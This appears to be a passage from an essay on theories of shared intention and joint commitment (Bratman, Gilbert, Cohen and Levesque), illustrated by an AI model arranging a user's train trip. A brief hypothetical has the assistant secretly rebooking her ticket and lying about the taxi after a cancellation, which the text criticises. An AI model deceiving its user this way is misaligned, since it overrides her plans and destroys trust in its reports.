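| Mesh | She plans to take a taxi to the station and catch the 9:00, and she intends her plans to fit the assistant's. |
| Belief | She believes that they will succeed if neither gives up, and that neither will carry on if the other stops. |
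| Interdependence | She would in fact stop relying on the joint plan if the assistant dropped it. |
| Common knowledge | She takes all of this to be common knowledge between them. |
| Responsiveness | She adjusts what she does to the assistant's messages and bookings, and expects it to adjust to her. |

Interdependence applies to Ana's intention that she and the assistant get her to Leeds together. If the assistant dropped out, she would give up that intention but still intend to get to Leeds, and she would look up the trains herself. An agent model that recorded only her goal of being in Leeds would leave out this difference and the reason she isn't checking the timetable.

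The shared intention survives the notice of the cancellation, since both still intend that they get Ana to Leeds and there may be other trains. But her sub-plan of catching the 9:00 is now impossible, so the two sets of sub-plans no longer mesh. The assistant intends to succeed through sub-plans that mesh, so it is under rational pressure to get hers changed, and the obvious way is to tell her about the cancellation. It could instead quietly exchange her ticket and send the taxi an hour early, with a made-up excuse. That might get her to her meeting, but it would treat her plans as something to work around, much like tricking a companion onto the New York train.

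This explanation of why the assistant should warn Ana illustrates Bratman's method well because it uses only the norms that govern the assistant's own intentions. The case is borderline for his theory, however, because he restricts it to what he calls *modest sociality*, small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, and Ana can presumably overrule her assistant.

### Why the conditions are only sufficient

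Bratman originally offered his conditions for shared intention as both necessary and sufficient. According to Butterfill's course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, he gave up the claim of necessity in 1997, remarking that shared intention "might be multiply realizable". Meeting the conditions is still enough for two people to share an intention, but they may also share one in some other way, without meeting every condition.

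Bratman needs only sufficient conditions for his main purpose, which is to show that planning agents who know about one another need nothing fundamentally new to act together. Such conditions are less helpful to a program that has to work out whether it shares an intention with someone, because they may share one even if a condition fails.

Ludwig accepts Bratman's purpose but thinks his list of conditions is too long. Sufficient conditions remain sufficient if we add that everyone must wear an orange hat, so an account of what shared intention consists in should include only the conditions that are needed. Ludwig doubts that the beliefs, the interdependence or the common knowledge are needed. When the stakes are high, people may reasonably intend to do something together while doubting that they will succeed, or that the others will persist. If they succeed in the way they intended, they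 have surely done it together intentionally.

This is a good argument about what constitutes a shared intention. But the disputed conditions also explain why partners can rely on one another, and a language-understanding system can use them to predict its partner's behaviour even if they aren't part of the definition.

Ludwig also argues that mesh comes in degrees. Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. Through a misunderstanding, Jake starts further round than Sue thinks. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point, and the house is finished although their sub-plans never quite meshed. They still seem to have painted it together intentionally. Bratman can reply that he requires full mesh only as part of a sufficient set of conditions, but Ludwig points out that small failures of this kind are possible almost everywhere,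 so a theory that excludes them may cover little of ordinary life. Such failures are common in conversation. If Ana expects a seat in coach C and the assistant has booked one in coach B, their plans differ, but the difference doesn't threaten the trip.

### Can I intend what you must also decide?

Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) raises the most direct objection to the intention condition. Velleman argues that to intend something is to settle it, and that people can settle only what is up to them. You can have the goal of winning a fellowship, but you can't intend to win it, because the committee decides. Suppose you and I are going to lift a heavy sofa. If I intend that *we* lift it, I seem to have settled what we will both do, which leaves you nothing to decide. Yet to have the matching intention, you must settle the same question. The model therefore seems to need "more discretion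 than there is to go around". A commanding officer can intend what "we" will do, but only because the others will obey.

Bratman's reply relies on interdependence. I know that you will keep your intention if I keep mine, and that if we both keep them we will lift the sofa. So keeping my intention helps bring about the lift, partly by leading you to keep yours. I can see the outcome as depending on my decision without denying that you decide freely, because I am relying on a prediction about what you will freely do. You are in the same position. In a note to the same article, Velleman says that Bratman has "successfully refuted" the objection, and that it remains in the text because Bratman's reply quotes it.

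A related difficulty is that if my intention depends on yours and yours on mine, it is hard to see how either of us could form one first. Alonso (2017), in *Reductive Views of Shared Intention*, attributes this objection to Abraham Roth. Bratman requires only that the intentions depend on each other to *persist*, not to start. I can also form mine first if I am confident you will respond by forming yours. Ana might suggest the 9:00 train, knowing that the assistant always agrees to a reasonable one. If she had no idea how it would respond, she could still propose that they arrange the trip together and hope that they would, but on Bratman's view she couldn't yet intend it.

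### Circularity

If J already means something cooperative, the intention condition uses the idea that Bratman is trying to explain. John Searle had raised a similar problem for an earlier theory by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, in which each member of a group intends to do their part. If "their part" means their part in a collective effort, the theory is circular. If it doesn't, Searle argued, the theory is too weak. He imagined business-school graduates who believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand, so each pursues selfish interests as their part in helping humanity. These graduates meet the theory's conditions without acting together.

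Searle concluded that people have a primitive kind of intention, a *we-intention*, that cannot be analysed into ordinary intentions. A person could have a we-intention alone. I might we-intend that we push a stalled car even if you are only stretching your calves against it, or if I am hallucinating and nobody else is there. Having a we-intention therefore establishes little about the relation between partners, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that Searle leaves that relation largely unexplained.

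Bratman avoids the circle by describing J neutrally. His intention condition uses a sense of "walking down the street together" that also applies to you and the stranger, and the other conditions supply the cooperation. This works well for walking and painting, but less well for activities that seem cooperative by definition, such as Bratman's own example of having a conversation. For these, he adopts Christopher Kutz's suggestion to first explain shared intention using activities that have neutral descriptions, and then use the resulting concept in the contents of more complex intentions. The procedure isn't circular as long as the simple cases don't depend on the complex ones.

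### Is common knowledge necessary?

In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, Blomberg (2016) argues that theorists like Bratman have mostly taken the common-knowledge condition for granted and should drop it. Without it, people can still be jointly responsible for what they do and treat each other as partners instead of tools. Blomberg rejects two of three arguments for keeping the condition and finds the third intuitively compelling, but argues that it depends on premises that someone who reduces shared intention to individual attitudes can't use.

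Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, describes cases in which common knowledge would have prevented the joint action. In one, Sarah and Bob go jogging. Sarah intends that they jog together only because she believes Bob would keep running if it rained. In fact he would give up, but the sun shines and they finish happily. In another case, two people travel from Baltimore to Philadelphia together. One wants to go on to New York and the other to Ocean City, and each wrongly believes the other is heading for the same place. Had either known the truth, they would have flown separately. They discover the mistake in Philadelphia, but Schönherr says they did go there together.

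The Philadelphia case is harder to accept than the jogging case, since the travellers agree only on something neither cares about for its own sake. But the jogging case alone shows that partners can act together while one is wrong about what the other would do. Ana and the assistant may have the same hidden disagreement. She may assume that it would book a coach if the trains failed, while it is set up to book only trains, and nothing reveals this while the trains are running.

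None of this refutes the claim that Bratman's conditions are sufficient. Lederman's argument about the sailboat is more of a problem for Bratman, because if people rarely or never have common knowledge, they rarely or never meet the 1993 conditions. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman requires only that the conditions be "to a large extent out in the open" and that each person be able to find out about them from evidence. This weaker requirement still lets partners plan together, which was his reason for requiring common knowledge, but it doesn't demand endless levels of knowledge.

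### What partners owe each other

Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out something essential, the *joint commitment* made by people who act together. She doesn't analyse this into individual commitments. Each participant owes it to the others to do their part, and nobody may change the plan or withdraw without the others' agreement. She holds that the participants form a "plural subject" that literally has the intention. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) compares this to siblings sharing a parent, since one mental state has two or more subjects. Bratman doubts that two people walking together could be a subject, because a subject needs a fairly coherent web of attitudes and they normally share only a few.

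Bratman disputes the claim about obligation with cases in which people seem to act together without owing each other anything. Two acquaintances meet by chance, walk together for a moment and part. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". In other cases, one person coerces another into taking part, or two people cooperate in ethnic cleansing. If a participant in one of these activities stopped without warning, the other might be surprised, but acting contrary to someone's expectation doesn't in itself violate an entitlement. Bratman adds that obligation doesn't explain the coordination. A cellist keeps time with the viola because she intends that they play the quartet, their sub-plans mesh, and they pay close attention to each other. This explanation works whether or not she owes the violist anything.

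Bratman agrees that partners usually have obligations. He traces them to ordinary morality, for example to the assurances people give and the reliance they invite, and not to shared intention as such. The cases support him, although they will be less persuasive to someone who thinks that even the chance walkers owe each other a goodbye.

Bratman's norms, however, do not require the assistant to tell Ana if it stops arranging her trip. The assistant is irrational if it keeps its intention and does nothing about the cancellation. But if it decides that the trip is no longer worth arranging and drops the intention, the demands for consistency and suitable means lapse, because they apply only while it has the intention. The norm of stability counts against dropping plans without a good reason, but a cancelled train may be a good reason. If the assistant still ought to tell Ana that it has stopped,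 this must be because it let her rely on it. Cohen and Levesque, by contrast, include the aim of telling one's partner in their definition of joint commitment.

### Children and other simple agents

Infants tidy up toys with adults and bounce balls with them on a trampoline. Several psychologists think such activities help children learn to understand minds. Butterfill argues that if they are right, the activities can't involve shared intention as Bratman describes it. To satisfy the interlocking and mesh conditions, a child needs intentions about another person's intentions and sub-plans. The child would already have much of the understanding of minds that acting together was supposed to explain.

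Deborah Tollefsen objected in 2005 that the account is too demanding, and Elisabeth Pacherie later made a similar objection. The course notes *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention* give the evidence. Children as young as fourteen months spontaneously start joint actions with adults. But in a 2016 study by Markus Paulus, three- and five-year-olds did not take another person's actions into account when planning, although they could plan when using the same apparatus alone. Seven-year-olds did take the other person's actions into account and improved with practice, while adults did so from the first trial.

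One of Bratman's two replies is again that his conditions are only sufficient, so children may share intentions in some simpler way. Butterfill grants this but asks what the simpler way could be, given that any shared intention must help to coordinate plans. Habit can coordinate the plans of colleagues who always meet for lunch at the same place, but it doesn't help with a new task or an unfamiliar partner. People then need a general ability to keep track of one another's intentions, yet young children do act jointly in these situations. Butterfill therefore concludes that there is more than one kind of joint action, rather than that Bratman is wrong, and describes one that requires *shared goals* but no shared intentions.

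The other reply is that the complicated contents may be only implicit. Two friends may consciously think nothing more than "we're doing this together", but still be disposed to notice and support each other's plans. Bratman says that someone who fails to do so might react with "oh darn it!", and that a web of such dispositions may justify ascribing the full intention. This makes the account plausible for adults who never think about interlocking intentions. It helps less with three-year-olds if they lack the dispositions as well as the explicit thoughts.

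Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) proposes a "lite" alternative notion of shared intention. It draws on Michael Bacharach's theory of *team reasoning*, in which a person who identifies with a group asks "what should we do?" and then does their part, without needing to work out the partner's intentions one by one. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (2022) moves further from Bratman and explains acting jointly by collective goals. It doesn't assume any particular mental states behind those goals.

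These simpler accounts also suggest that a simpler program could coordinate with its user without any record of her intentions. If Ana took the 9:00 every Tuesday, the assistant could buy her ticket by routine. But to decide what to do on the day the train was cancelled, it would need a record of which of her plans depended on that train.

### Conversation as something people do together

Bratman lists having a conversation among his standard examples of acting together, alongside dancing and singing a duet. He excludes an exchange in which a language teacher guides a novice, because the teacher is in charge. Herbert Clark, one of the psychologists behind the Roxy example, treats language use in general as joint action in *Using Language* (1996). He holds that speaking and listening are roughly like the two pianists' parts in a duet, and that we therefore can't understand a conversation by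 studying the speaker and the listener separately and adding the results.

Not all talk meets Bratman's conditions. A recorded station announcement involves no mutual responsiveness. A thief who chats to a receptionist while an accomplice slips past responds to everything the receptionist says and relies on the receptionist's willingness to talk, but the thief's plan depends on frustrating the receptionist's plan. An honest argument is different because the two sides can agree to take turns and answer each other's points, even if both want to win. Ludwig similarly observes that chess players have conflicting plans for the result but compatible plans for playing the game.

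Conversation is also how people work out the details of other things they intend to do together. In chapter 7 of *Shared Agency*, Bratman treats this shared deliberation as a shared activity in its own right. It needs common ground, which includes what the participants will count as a reason as well as what they take to be true. For example, a hiring committee can have a shared policy of giving weight to teaching even if one member privately thinks that teaching matters little. As with Stalnaker's acceptance, the members need only go along with the policy for their discussion.

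Ana and the assistant might similarly have decided that arriving on time matters more than the ticket price. The assistant should then follow that policy when looking for another train, even if it normally picks the cheapest. Her question about the platform is part of this larger activity, so a helpful reply has to give her what she needs to make a new plan.

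## Cohen and Levesque's account of joint commitment

On Bratman's account, a partner who drops a shared intention without saying so breaks no norm of the intention itself. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built the opposite view into a logic. *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) describes an individual agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it, and uses this to analyse the roles that Bratman gives intentions. *On Acting Together*, which they published with Nunes the same year, extends the definitions to two agents.

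### The convoy

Suppose driver A leads the way and driver B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do this and will do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe all of this. Levesque and colleagues attribute essentially this model of joint action to Tuomela and Miller and to Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner. They argue that it fails once either driver can privately learn something.

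If A realises on the road that she doesn't know where B lives, she has to drop her intention to lead him, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away and leaving him puzzled. Or if B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, he has what he wanted and can pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how A will interpret it.

More considerate drivers would still have a problem, even if neither ever made such a discovery. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that she is lost and make other plans for getting home. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that he knows the way now and drive on. Even if A would stop whenever B did, B may not know this, so he may hesitate to pull over in case she misreads it. The same doubt can arise at every further level, as it did with the film at the Roxy.

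People who drive in convoy expect more of each other than other drivers do. Suppose B is following A. A signals when it is time to start, both try to stay in sight, and B signals when he knows his way. Until B signals, A assumes that he is still following. The drivers don't need to agree on these expectations explicitly, so Levesque and colleagues want them to follow from what acting together means.

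### One agent's commitment

The definitions use a few more symbols. ¬p means that p is false, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some later time. □p means that p is true from now on, so □¬p means that p will never be true. (UNTIL p q) means that q stays true until p is true.

A *persistent goal* is a goal that an agent x keeps until x has one of three reasons to drop it:

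```
(PGOAL x p q) =
    (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧
    (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
           (GOAL x ◇p))
```

In words, x believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and will go on wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. The condition q is x's reason for the goal. For example, Ana might have a persistent goal of taking the 9:00 train because she wants to be in Leeds by noon for a meeting. If she learned that the meeting had moved to York, she could drop the goal even though the train was still running.

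The UNTIL clause is about what will actually happen, so whether Ana has a persistent goal tonight depends partly on what she does tomorrow. This causes problems later in the theory.

An *intention* is a persistent goal of a special kind:

```
(INTEND x a q) =
    (PGOAL x (DONE x [UNTIL (DONE x a)
                            (BEL x (DOING x a))]?;a) q)
```

The part before "?;a" is a condition that must hold as the action a begins. So x is committed to having done a while believing throughout that x was doing it. If Ana boarded the 9:00 in the belief that it was the 9:20, she would have taken the right train without carrying out her intention.

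### From one agent to two

The obvious way to define a joint goal is to treat the pair as a single agent. Levesque and colleagues first try replacing each belief in the definition of a persistent goal with a mutual belief, and the goal with a *mutual goal*, MG, which means that x and y mutually believe that both have the goal:

```
First attempt:
(JPG x y p q) =
    (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧
    (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
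           (MG x y p))

where (MG x y p) = (MB x y (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p))
```

They credit Henry Kautz with noticing why this doesn't work. Suppose that A alone discovers that the goal is impossible. She must drop it, so the two no longer have a mutual goal. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until they *mutually* believe that it is impossible, and B doesn't yet know that it is. The UNTIL clause is therefore false, so A and B never had a joint goal.

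Letting the partners drop the goal as soon as they no longer mutually believe they can achieve it would not help either. Any uncertainty about the other driver would then end the agreement, which is what went wrong in the original convoy. An individual who believes a goal is impossible can simply give it up, but when one member of a team discovers this, the team as a whole may still not know it.

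The solution is to require less of each partner than the goal itself. A *weak goal* has three forms:

```
(WG x y p) =
    [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)]  ∨
    [(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]  ∨
    [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]
```

Either x still has the goal p, or x believes that p is true and wants this to be mutually believed, or x believes that p will never be true and wants that to be mutually believed. Levesque and colleagues remark that telling one's partner does for a team what introspection does for an individual.

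A *joint persistent goal* requires a mutual goal at the start, but only weak goals after that. The weak goals last until the partners have one of the three mutual beliefs listed in square brackets in the first attempt, which SETTLED abbreviates here:

```
(JPG x y p q) =
    (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧
    (UNTIL (SETTLED x y p q) (WMG x y p))

where (WMG x y p) = (MB x y (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p))
```

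Partners who are jointly committed to p can assume only that each of them either still has p as a goal or has given it up and intends to tell the others.

*Joint intention* stands to the joint persistent goal as intention stands to the persistent goal:

```
(JI x y a q) =
    (JPG x y (DONE x y c?;a) q)

where c = (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))
```

The two are committed to having done a together, while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it.

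### What follows from the definitions

Levesque and colleagues prove five theorems. The first shows that the joint definition generalises the individual one, since (JPG x x p) is equivalent to (PGOAL x p) when x and y are the same agent. An agent's mutual belief with itself is just its belief, so the last two forms of the weak goal apply only once the commitment has ended. The definition therefore reduces to an ordinary goal that persists.

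According to the second theorem, if x and y have a joint persistent goal, each also has it as an individual persistent goal. At any later time when x doesn't believe that p is true or impossible, the two can't mutually believe either of these things, because mutual belief includes x's belief. So x must still have a weak goal, and only its first form fits, in which x still wants p. This resolves a puzzle that Levesque and colleagues take from Searle about where individual intentions come from if joint intentions are not simply sums of them, given that it is individuals who act.

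The third and fourth theorems deal with private discoveries. If x learns that p is impossible, x drops the goal and the joint persistent goal ends. But the weak goal continues, and x now has a *persistent* goal of making it mutually believed that p is impossible. The same happens if x learns that p is already true. Both theorems assume that x won't later change its mind about the discovery. The fifth theorem applies this to the convoy: if B comes to know his way home, he is committed to making that mutually believed, for example by signalling.

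So a partner has to do more than achieve the goal. Levesque and colleagues think this is why contracts normally specify something concrete to deliver, and why it would be strange to sign one that merely required someone to think about something.

An agent also has to keep working when it only *suspects* that its partner has stopped. It can count on its partner to tell it if the goal is hopeless. If both gave up at the first doubt, the project would collapse, much as two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do badly when each picks the individually safest option. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe partners as accepting some overhead in return for a joint effort that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

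Partners with a joint *intention* are both committed to the whole action, so neither will intentionally make the other's part impossible, and one who sees the other struggling may redo their own part so that the whole action succeeds. But neither is committed to doing their part alone. If you and I jointly intend to lift a piano and I find that you can't lift your end, I don't have to lift mine.

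### The cancelled train, clause by clause

In the train case, let p be "Ana takes the 9:00", q be "Ana wants to be in Leeds by noon", *s* be the assistant and *a* be Ana. Suppose again that a program can have goals in the required sense. Before the cancellation, each clause of the joint persistent goal holds. The table shows what happens to each clause from then on.

| Clause | Before the cancellation | After the assistant reads the notice | After Ana knows and has replied |
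|---|---|---|---|
| (MB s a ¬p): she hasn't taken the train | True | True | True |
| (MG s a p): both want her to take it | True | False | False |
| (WG s a p): the assistant's weak goal | True in its first form | True in its third form | No longer required |
| (WG a s p): Ana's weak goal | True in its first form | True in its first form | No longer required |
| (WMG s a p): mutual belief in both weak goals | True | True | No longer required |
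| (MB s a □¬p): she will never take it | False | False | True |
| (JPG s a p q) | True | False | False |

The middle column shows why the weak goal is useful. Ana still wants to take the 9:00, but the assistant no longer wants her to. She believes that the assistant either wants her on the train or is going to tell her why not, and this is still true. That mutual belief still connects them after the joint goal has ended.

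If the assistant were going to read the notice and do nothing, the last row would be false in the first column too. Ana would be planning her morning around a joint commitment that didn't exist, and she couldn't learn this from anything she observed that evening.

Sending a message doesn't immediately move them to the third column. The assistant still has its goal while the message is unread, and even after Ana reads the message, the assistant doesn't know that she has. Her reply of "OK, thanks" settles the matter for practical purposes. If both had learned about the cancellation separately, each would have the weak goal in its third form and would write to warn the other. The theory thus predicts the crossed messages that opened the discussion of shared belief.

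The 1990 definition deals less well with a reason that no longer holds. Suppose the assistant learns that the meeting is off, so q is false, but the 9:00 is still running. None of the three forms of the weak goal covers this case. The assistant must therefore keep wanting Ana to catch the train until they mutually believe that the trip is pointless, but the definition gives it no goal of telling her. Cohen and Levesque fixed this in 1991, in the version of the definition that Smith and Cohen use in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996). That version adds a fourth form, in which the agent believes that q is false and wants this to be mutually believed.

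### How partners enter and leave a commitment

Smith and Cohen also define the speech acts that create and end joint goals. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to buy her a ticket. On their definition, a sincere request already commits her to telling the assistant if she changes her mind or finds that the purchase is impossible. The assistant has no commitment to her yet and can refuse. If it agrees, they have a joint persistent goal that it buy the ticket. When it reports that it has bought the ticket and she believes the report, both drop the goal of buying it, but each must still make it mutually believed that the ticket has been bought. The commitment ends once she acknowledges the report.

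An offer can bind the speaker much less. In *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues imagine a bystander who sees someone laden with packages, says "Let me help you" and reaches for the door. The bystander is committed only while the other person seems to want help, and may stop without saying so. Smith and colleagues recommend this arrangement only where little depends on it. For anything long or expensive, they define a standing offer, which creates a joint commitment once the other party accepts and the first party confirms. An assistant that writes "I can keep an eye on the 9:00 if you like" does not yet have a duty to report, and whether it takes one on depends largely on Ana's answer.

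### "Ready", "uh-huh" and "OK"

Joint intention requires partners to believe mutually, throughout the action, that it is under way. Levesque and colleagues therefore expect partners to say something like "ready" at the start, to signal when a turn passes from one to the other, and to say "uh-huh" now and then to maintain the mutual belief.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Confirmations and Joint Action*, use joint intention to explain why people in a recent experiment constantly used confirmations. Two people who jointly intend to finish a task each need to know that they both take the current step to be done. The hearer's repeated confirmations are harder to explain if one person is only making plans and the other is only recognising them. Levesque, in *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, also derives elaborations, requests for clarification and markers of time from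 joint intention. Cohen and Levesque (1994), in *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog*, ask why people being spoken to don't just walk away, and answer that taking part in a dialogue requires at least a joint commitment to understand one another. They also warn that extending the analysis from task-oriented telephone calls to dialogue in general will be difficult and would mean giving up their simple treatment of literal meaning.

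These explanations came after the observations, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Later data fit the theory fairly well. In *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, Bangerter and Clark (2003) drew on eight collections of spontaneous conversation, totalling about 3.5 million words. In some of them, one person directed another in arranging shapes or building a Lego model. The speakers used "uh-huh", "m-hm" and "yeah" to continue within a step of the task, and "okay" and "all right" to enter or leave a step.

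In Cohen and Levesque's terms, "uh-huh" would maintain the mutual belief that a step is under way, whereas "okay" would create the mutual belief that it is finished or that the next has begun. But their logic does not imply that English speakers will use different words for these purposes. Bangerter and Clark explain the pattern by how joint activities divide into projects and subprojects, without using the definition of a joint persistent goal. Their results support the broader idea that people use such words to coordinate a joint activity, not just to manage turn-taking.

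### What the definitions assume

The logic describes idealised agents with perfect introspection, who always know what they believe and want. This assumption is more plausible for a program that can look up its own goals than for a person, who may lose interest in a project some time before noticing. Until they notice, they can't report the change, even if they mean to.

The agents' beliefs are also consistent. In the standard semantics, an agent with contradictory beliefs would believe everything, including that every goal had been achieved, so all its commitments would end at once. A more harmful idealisation here is that BEL covers everything that follows from an agent's beliefs. Suppose the assistant has stored the facts that a bridge is closed until noon and that the 9:00 train has to cross it, but hasn't put them together. Under the logic, it already believes that the train won't run,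 and so is committed to telling Ana this before it has worked it out.

Levesque and colleagues also assume that partners can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief. The coordinated attack problem shows how strong this assumption is when messages can get lost. They suggest using q as an escape clause, which could include an expiry date. Ana and the assistant might treat the plan as settled only until 8:30 unless one of them renews it. They would still need to agree that the time had passed, but this is easier with a clock they can both see than with an unanswered message.

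In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe describes a less straightforward case from a military simulation. A company of helicopters, each flown by a program, waited at a holding point while a single scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. These programs followed hand-written coordination plans, but a duty to inform wouldn't have helped either, because the only member with anything to report could no longer do so. The others needed a way to notice that no report had come and give the scouting job to someone else. In response, Tambe built STEAM, a program that lets team members monitor one another's performance and reorganise the team.

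### Suspicion

Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, if one party to an international treaty doubts that the other shares its goals, the two have no joint commitment. They call this "sad, but true". Joint commitment requires a mutual belief that the goals are shared, and doubt at any level rules that out, even if I only believe that you believe that I am suspicious.

This is compatible with their claim that a partner must keep going when it suspects that the other has stopped, because a weak goal allows for some doubts but not others. B can wonder whether A has discovered that she is lost, since she would still have a weak goal and would be about to tell him. But if he wonders whether she cares about getting him home at all, he no longer believes that she has even a weak goal, and the joint commitment fails.

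Even so, the result seems too strict. People with mild doubts about each other run businesses together and drive in convoy. If Lederman is right about mutual belief, hardly anyone has ever had a joint persistent goal. Friedenberg and Halpern cite *On Acting Together* among the works that wrongly treat common belief as necessary for joint behaviour. The two generals in their example would not meet the paper's definition, because one knew nothing of the plan when the other laid the traps. Friedenberg and Halpern also point out that firefighters start work before anyone knows who else will arrive, whereas a joint persistent goal has named parties from the start.

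A program can avoid much of this by acting on its own *belief* that it and Ana have a joint persistent goal. If that belief is false, the assistant will send her a report she wasn't expecting, which is a less serious mistake than saying nothing when they do share the goal.

### Objections to the logic

In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (1991) objects to the way the individual theory treats commitment. He imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars to get into the history books, and then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe hasn't been to Mars, going there is still possible, and he still wants to get into the history books. He therefore meets none of the conditions for dropping a persistent goal, although dropping it would be sensible.

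Singh thinks that if Cohen and Levesque allowed an agent to drop a goal when it takes too much effort, their theory would reduce to the advice to intend something for as long as it is useful. An agent who followed that advice would have to keep recalculating whether the goal was still useful, which forming intentions was supposed to make unnecessary. Singh would instead let an agent decide at the start how much effort a goal is worth, and reconsider only when it has spent about that much.

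One could answer that q can be any condition, including "the training is bearable". That rescues the definition, but when to give up then depends on q, about which Cohen and Levesque say little. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) similarly objects that they don't analyse the other reasons for abandoning a persistent goal.

Singh raised three more technical objections in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) describe these objections and try to answer them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

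The first concerns a theorem that committed agents succeed. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever. If an agent never comes to believe its goal impossible, and is always right when it believes the goal achieved, then, leaving aside q, it can drop the goal only once the goal has been achieved. The goal must therefore be achieved at some point. This argument doesn't require the agent to do anything. If Ana had a persistent goal that it snow in Leeds in July, and never came to believe this impossible, it would have to snow. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent that keeps a goal and never finds it impossible must eventually form a plan and act on it.

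Singh's second objection is that, on this account, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To have a persistent goal of having done something, an agent must believe that it hasn't just done it. An agent that has just rung an alarm therefore can't intend to ring it again. Joint intention has the same structure, so two people who had just lifted a bench together couldn't jointly intend to lift the next one in the same way. Creel and colleagues reply that we intend actions for their outcomes, which differ each time. Each blow of an axe is meant to make a deeper cut, and a second ring of the alarm is meant to warn whoever is within earshot by then. This reply works for axes and alarms but is more awkward for dancing, which Cohen and Levesque themselves list among the things people do together for their own sake.

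The remaining objection concerns carrying out two plans at once. The original definition requires an agent to believe that it is about to perform the whole sequence of steps that will fulfil its intention. An assistant booking a taxi and a train would therefore have to know in advance exactly how the steps of the two jobs would alternate. Creel and colleagues allow an agent to pursue several intentions at once by distinguishing a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent has a plan that it believes will succeed right away. The intentions pursued together can then be weak ones.

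These replies seem adequate, although Creel and colleagues admit that their version still implies that agents believe all the consequences of their beliefs. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention used Cohen and Levesque's definition, and they treated intention as a basic notion instead. This doesn't obviously weaken the joint theory, since its addition is the weak goal, which one could attach to a different account of intention.

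The joint theory itself has a more serious gap. Smith and Cohen concede in a footnote that if a partner simply changes its mind, one would like to say that it has violated the joint commitment. The model allows only the conclusion that there never was one. This is Kautz's problem again, which the weak goal solved for partners who learn something but not for partners who just stop caring. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) instead treats commitments as norms that groups can create, change and cancel over time, so a cancelled commitment still counts as having existed.

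### Compared with Bratman

Both accounts reduce acting together to the attitudes of individuals and require those attitudes to be more or less known to all the participants. They differ on almost everything important about how to handle things going wrong.

| | Bratman | Cohen and Levesque |
|---|---|---|
| What the partners share | Interlocking intentions that they act together, through sub-plans that mesh | A goal, and mutual belief that each will pursue it or report on it |
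| When one may withdraw | After reconsidering, if there is good reason to | On believing that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant |
| Duty to inform | Not part of shared intention; ordinary morality usually supplies one | Part of the definition |
| Use in a program | Explains what to plan for; gives no rule for when to report | A specification that programmers have followed |

Cohen and Levesque's account is not stricter than Bratman's in every respect, since a joint persistent goal puts no condition on *how* the partners mean to achieve p. In Bratman's Mafia case, two people each plan to force the other to come for a walk. If this were out in the open, and each would tell the other on finding the walk impossible, the definition would allow them to have a joint persistent goal that they go. Bratman's interlocking condition excludes them. Likewise, an assistant that secretly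 rebooked Ana's ticket and lied to her about the taxi would violate Bratman's requirement that plans mesh. On Cohen and Levesque's account, its failure would be not telling her about the 9:00.

Cohen and Levesque also disagree with Bratman about how partners depend on each other. Bratman holds that each partner's intention persists only if the other's does. Cohen and Levesque's drivers keep going despite considerable uncertainty about each other, because each relies on the other to tell them if the plan fails.

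Cohen and Levesque's agents have a persistent *goal* of informing their partner, which is a "duty" only in a loose sense, because the logic does not include obligations between partners. When the assistant stays silent, Ana may feel wronged, and Gilbert would agree that she has been. Cohen and Levesque's account implies only that she was mistaken about having a joint commitment. For a person, this is a poor account of betrayal, but a designer may not mind, since the specification is meant for building an assistant that does report.

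Smith and Cohen stress that the formulas are a specification for designers and that the agents aren't supposed to manipulate them. Tambe's STEAM follows Cohen and Levesque's theory with about 300 general rules, which also borrow from a rival theory called SharedPlans. Tambe used STEAM for two kinds of helicopter team and a simulated football team. In the earlier version of the helicopter simulation, one pilot shot down a threat the company was trying to avoid and told nobody, so the others planned a needless detour. The theory covers this kind of private discovery.

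The specification still leaves open when and how to report, and *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes that it sets no precise policy for reaching mutual belief. Nicholas Jennings's agents announced success as soon as they believed they had achieved it, while STEAM weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk that the team will become uncoordinated. The simple policy is probably good enough for the assistant, because a message would inconvenience Ana much less than a missed train. But even that policy requires a record of whether she already knows about the cancellation, or the assistant will keep sending her the same warning.

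## How a program stores another agent's beliefs, and how deep the nesting must go

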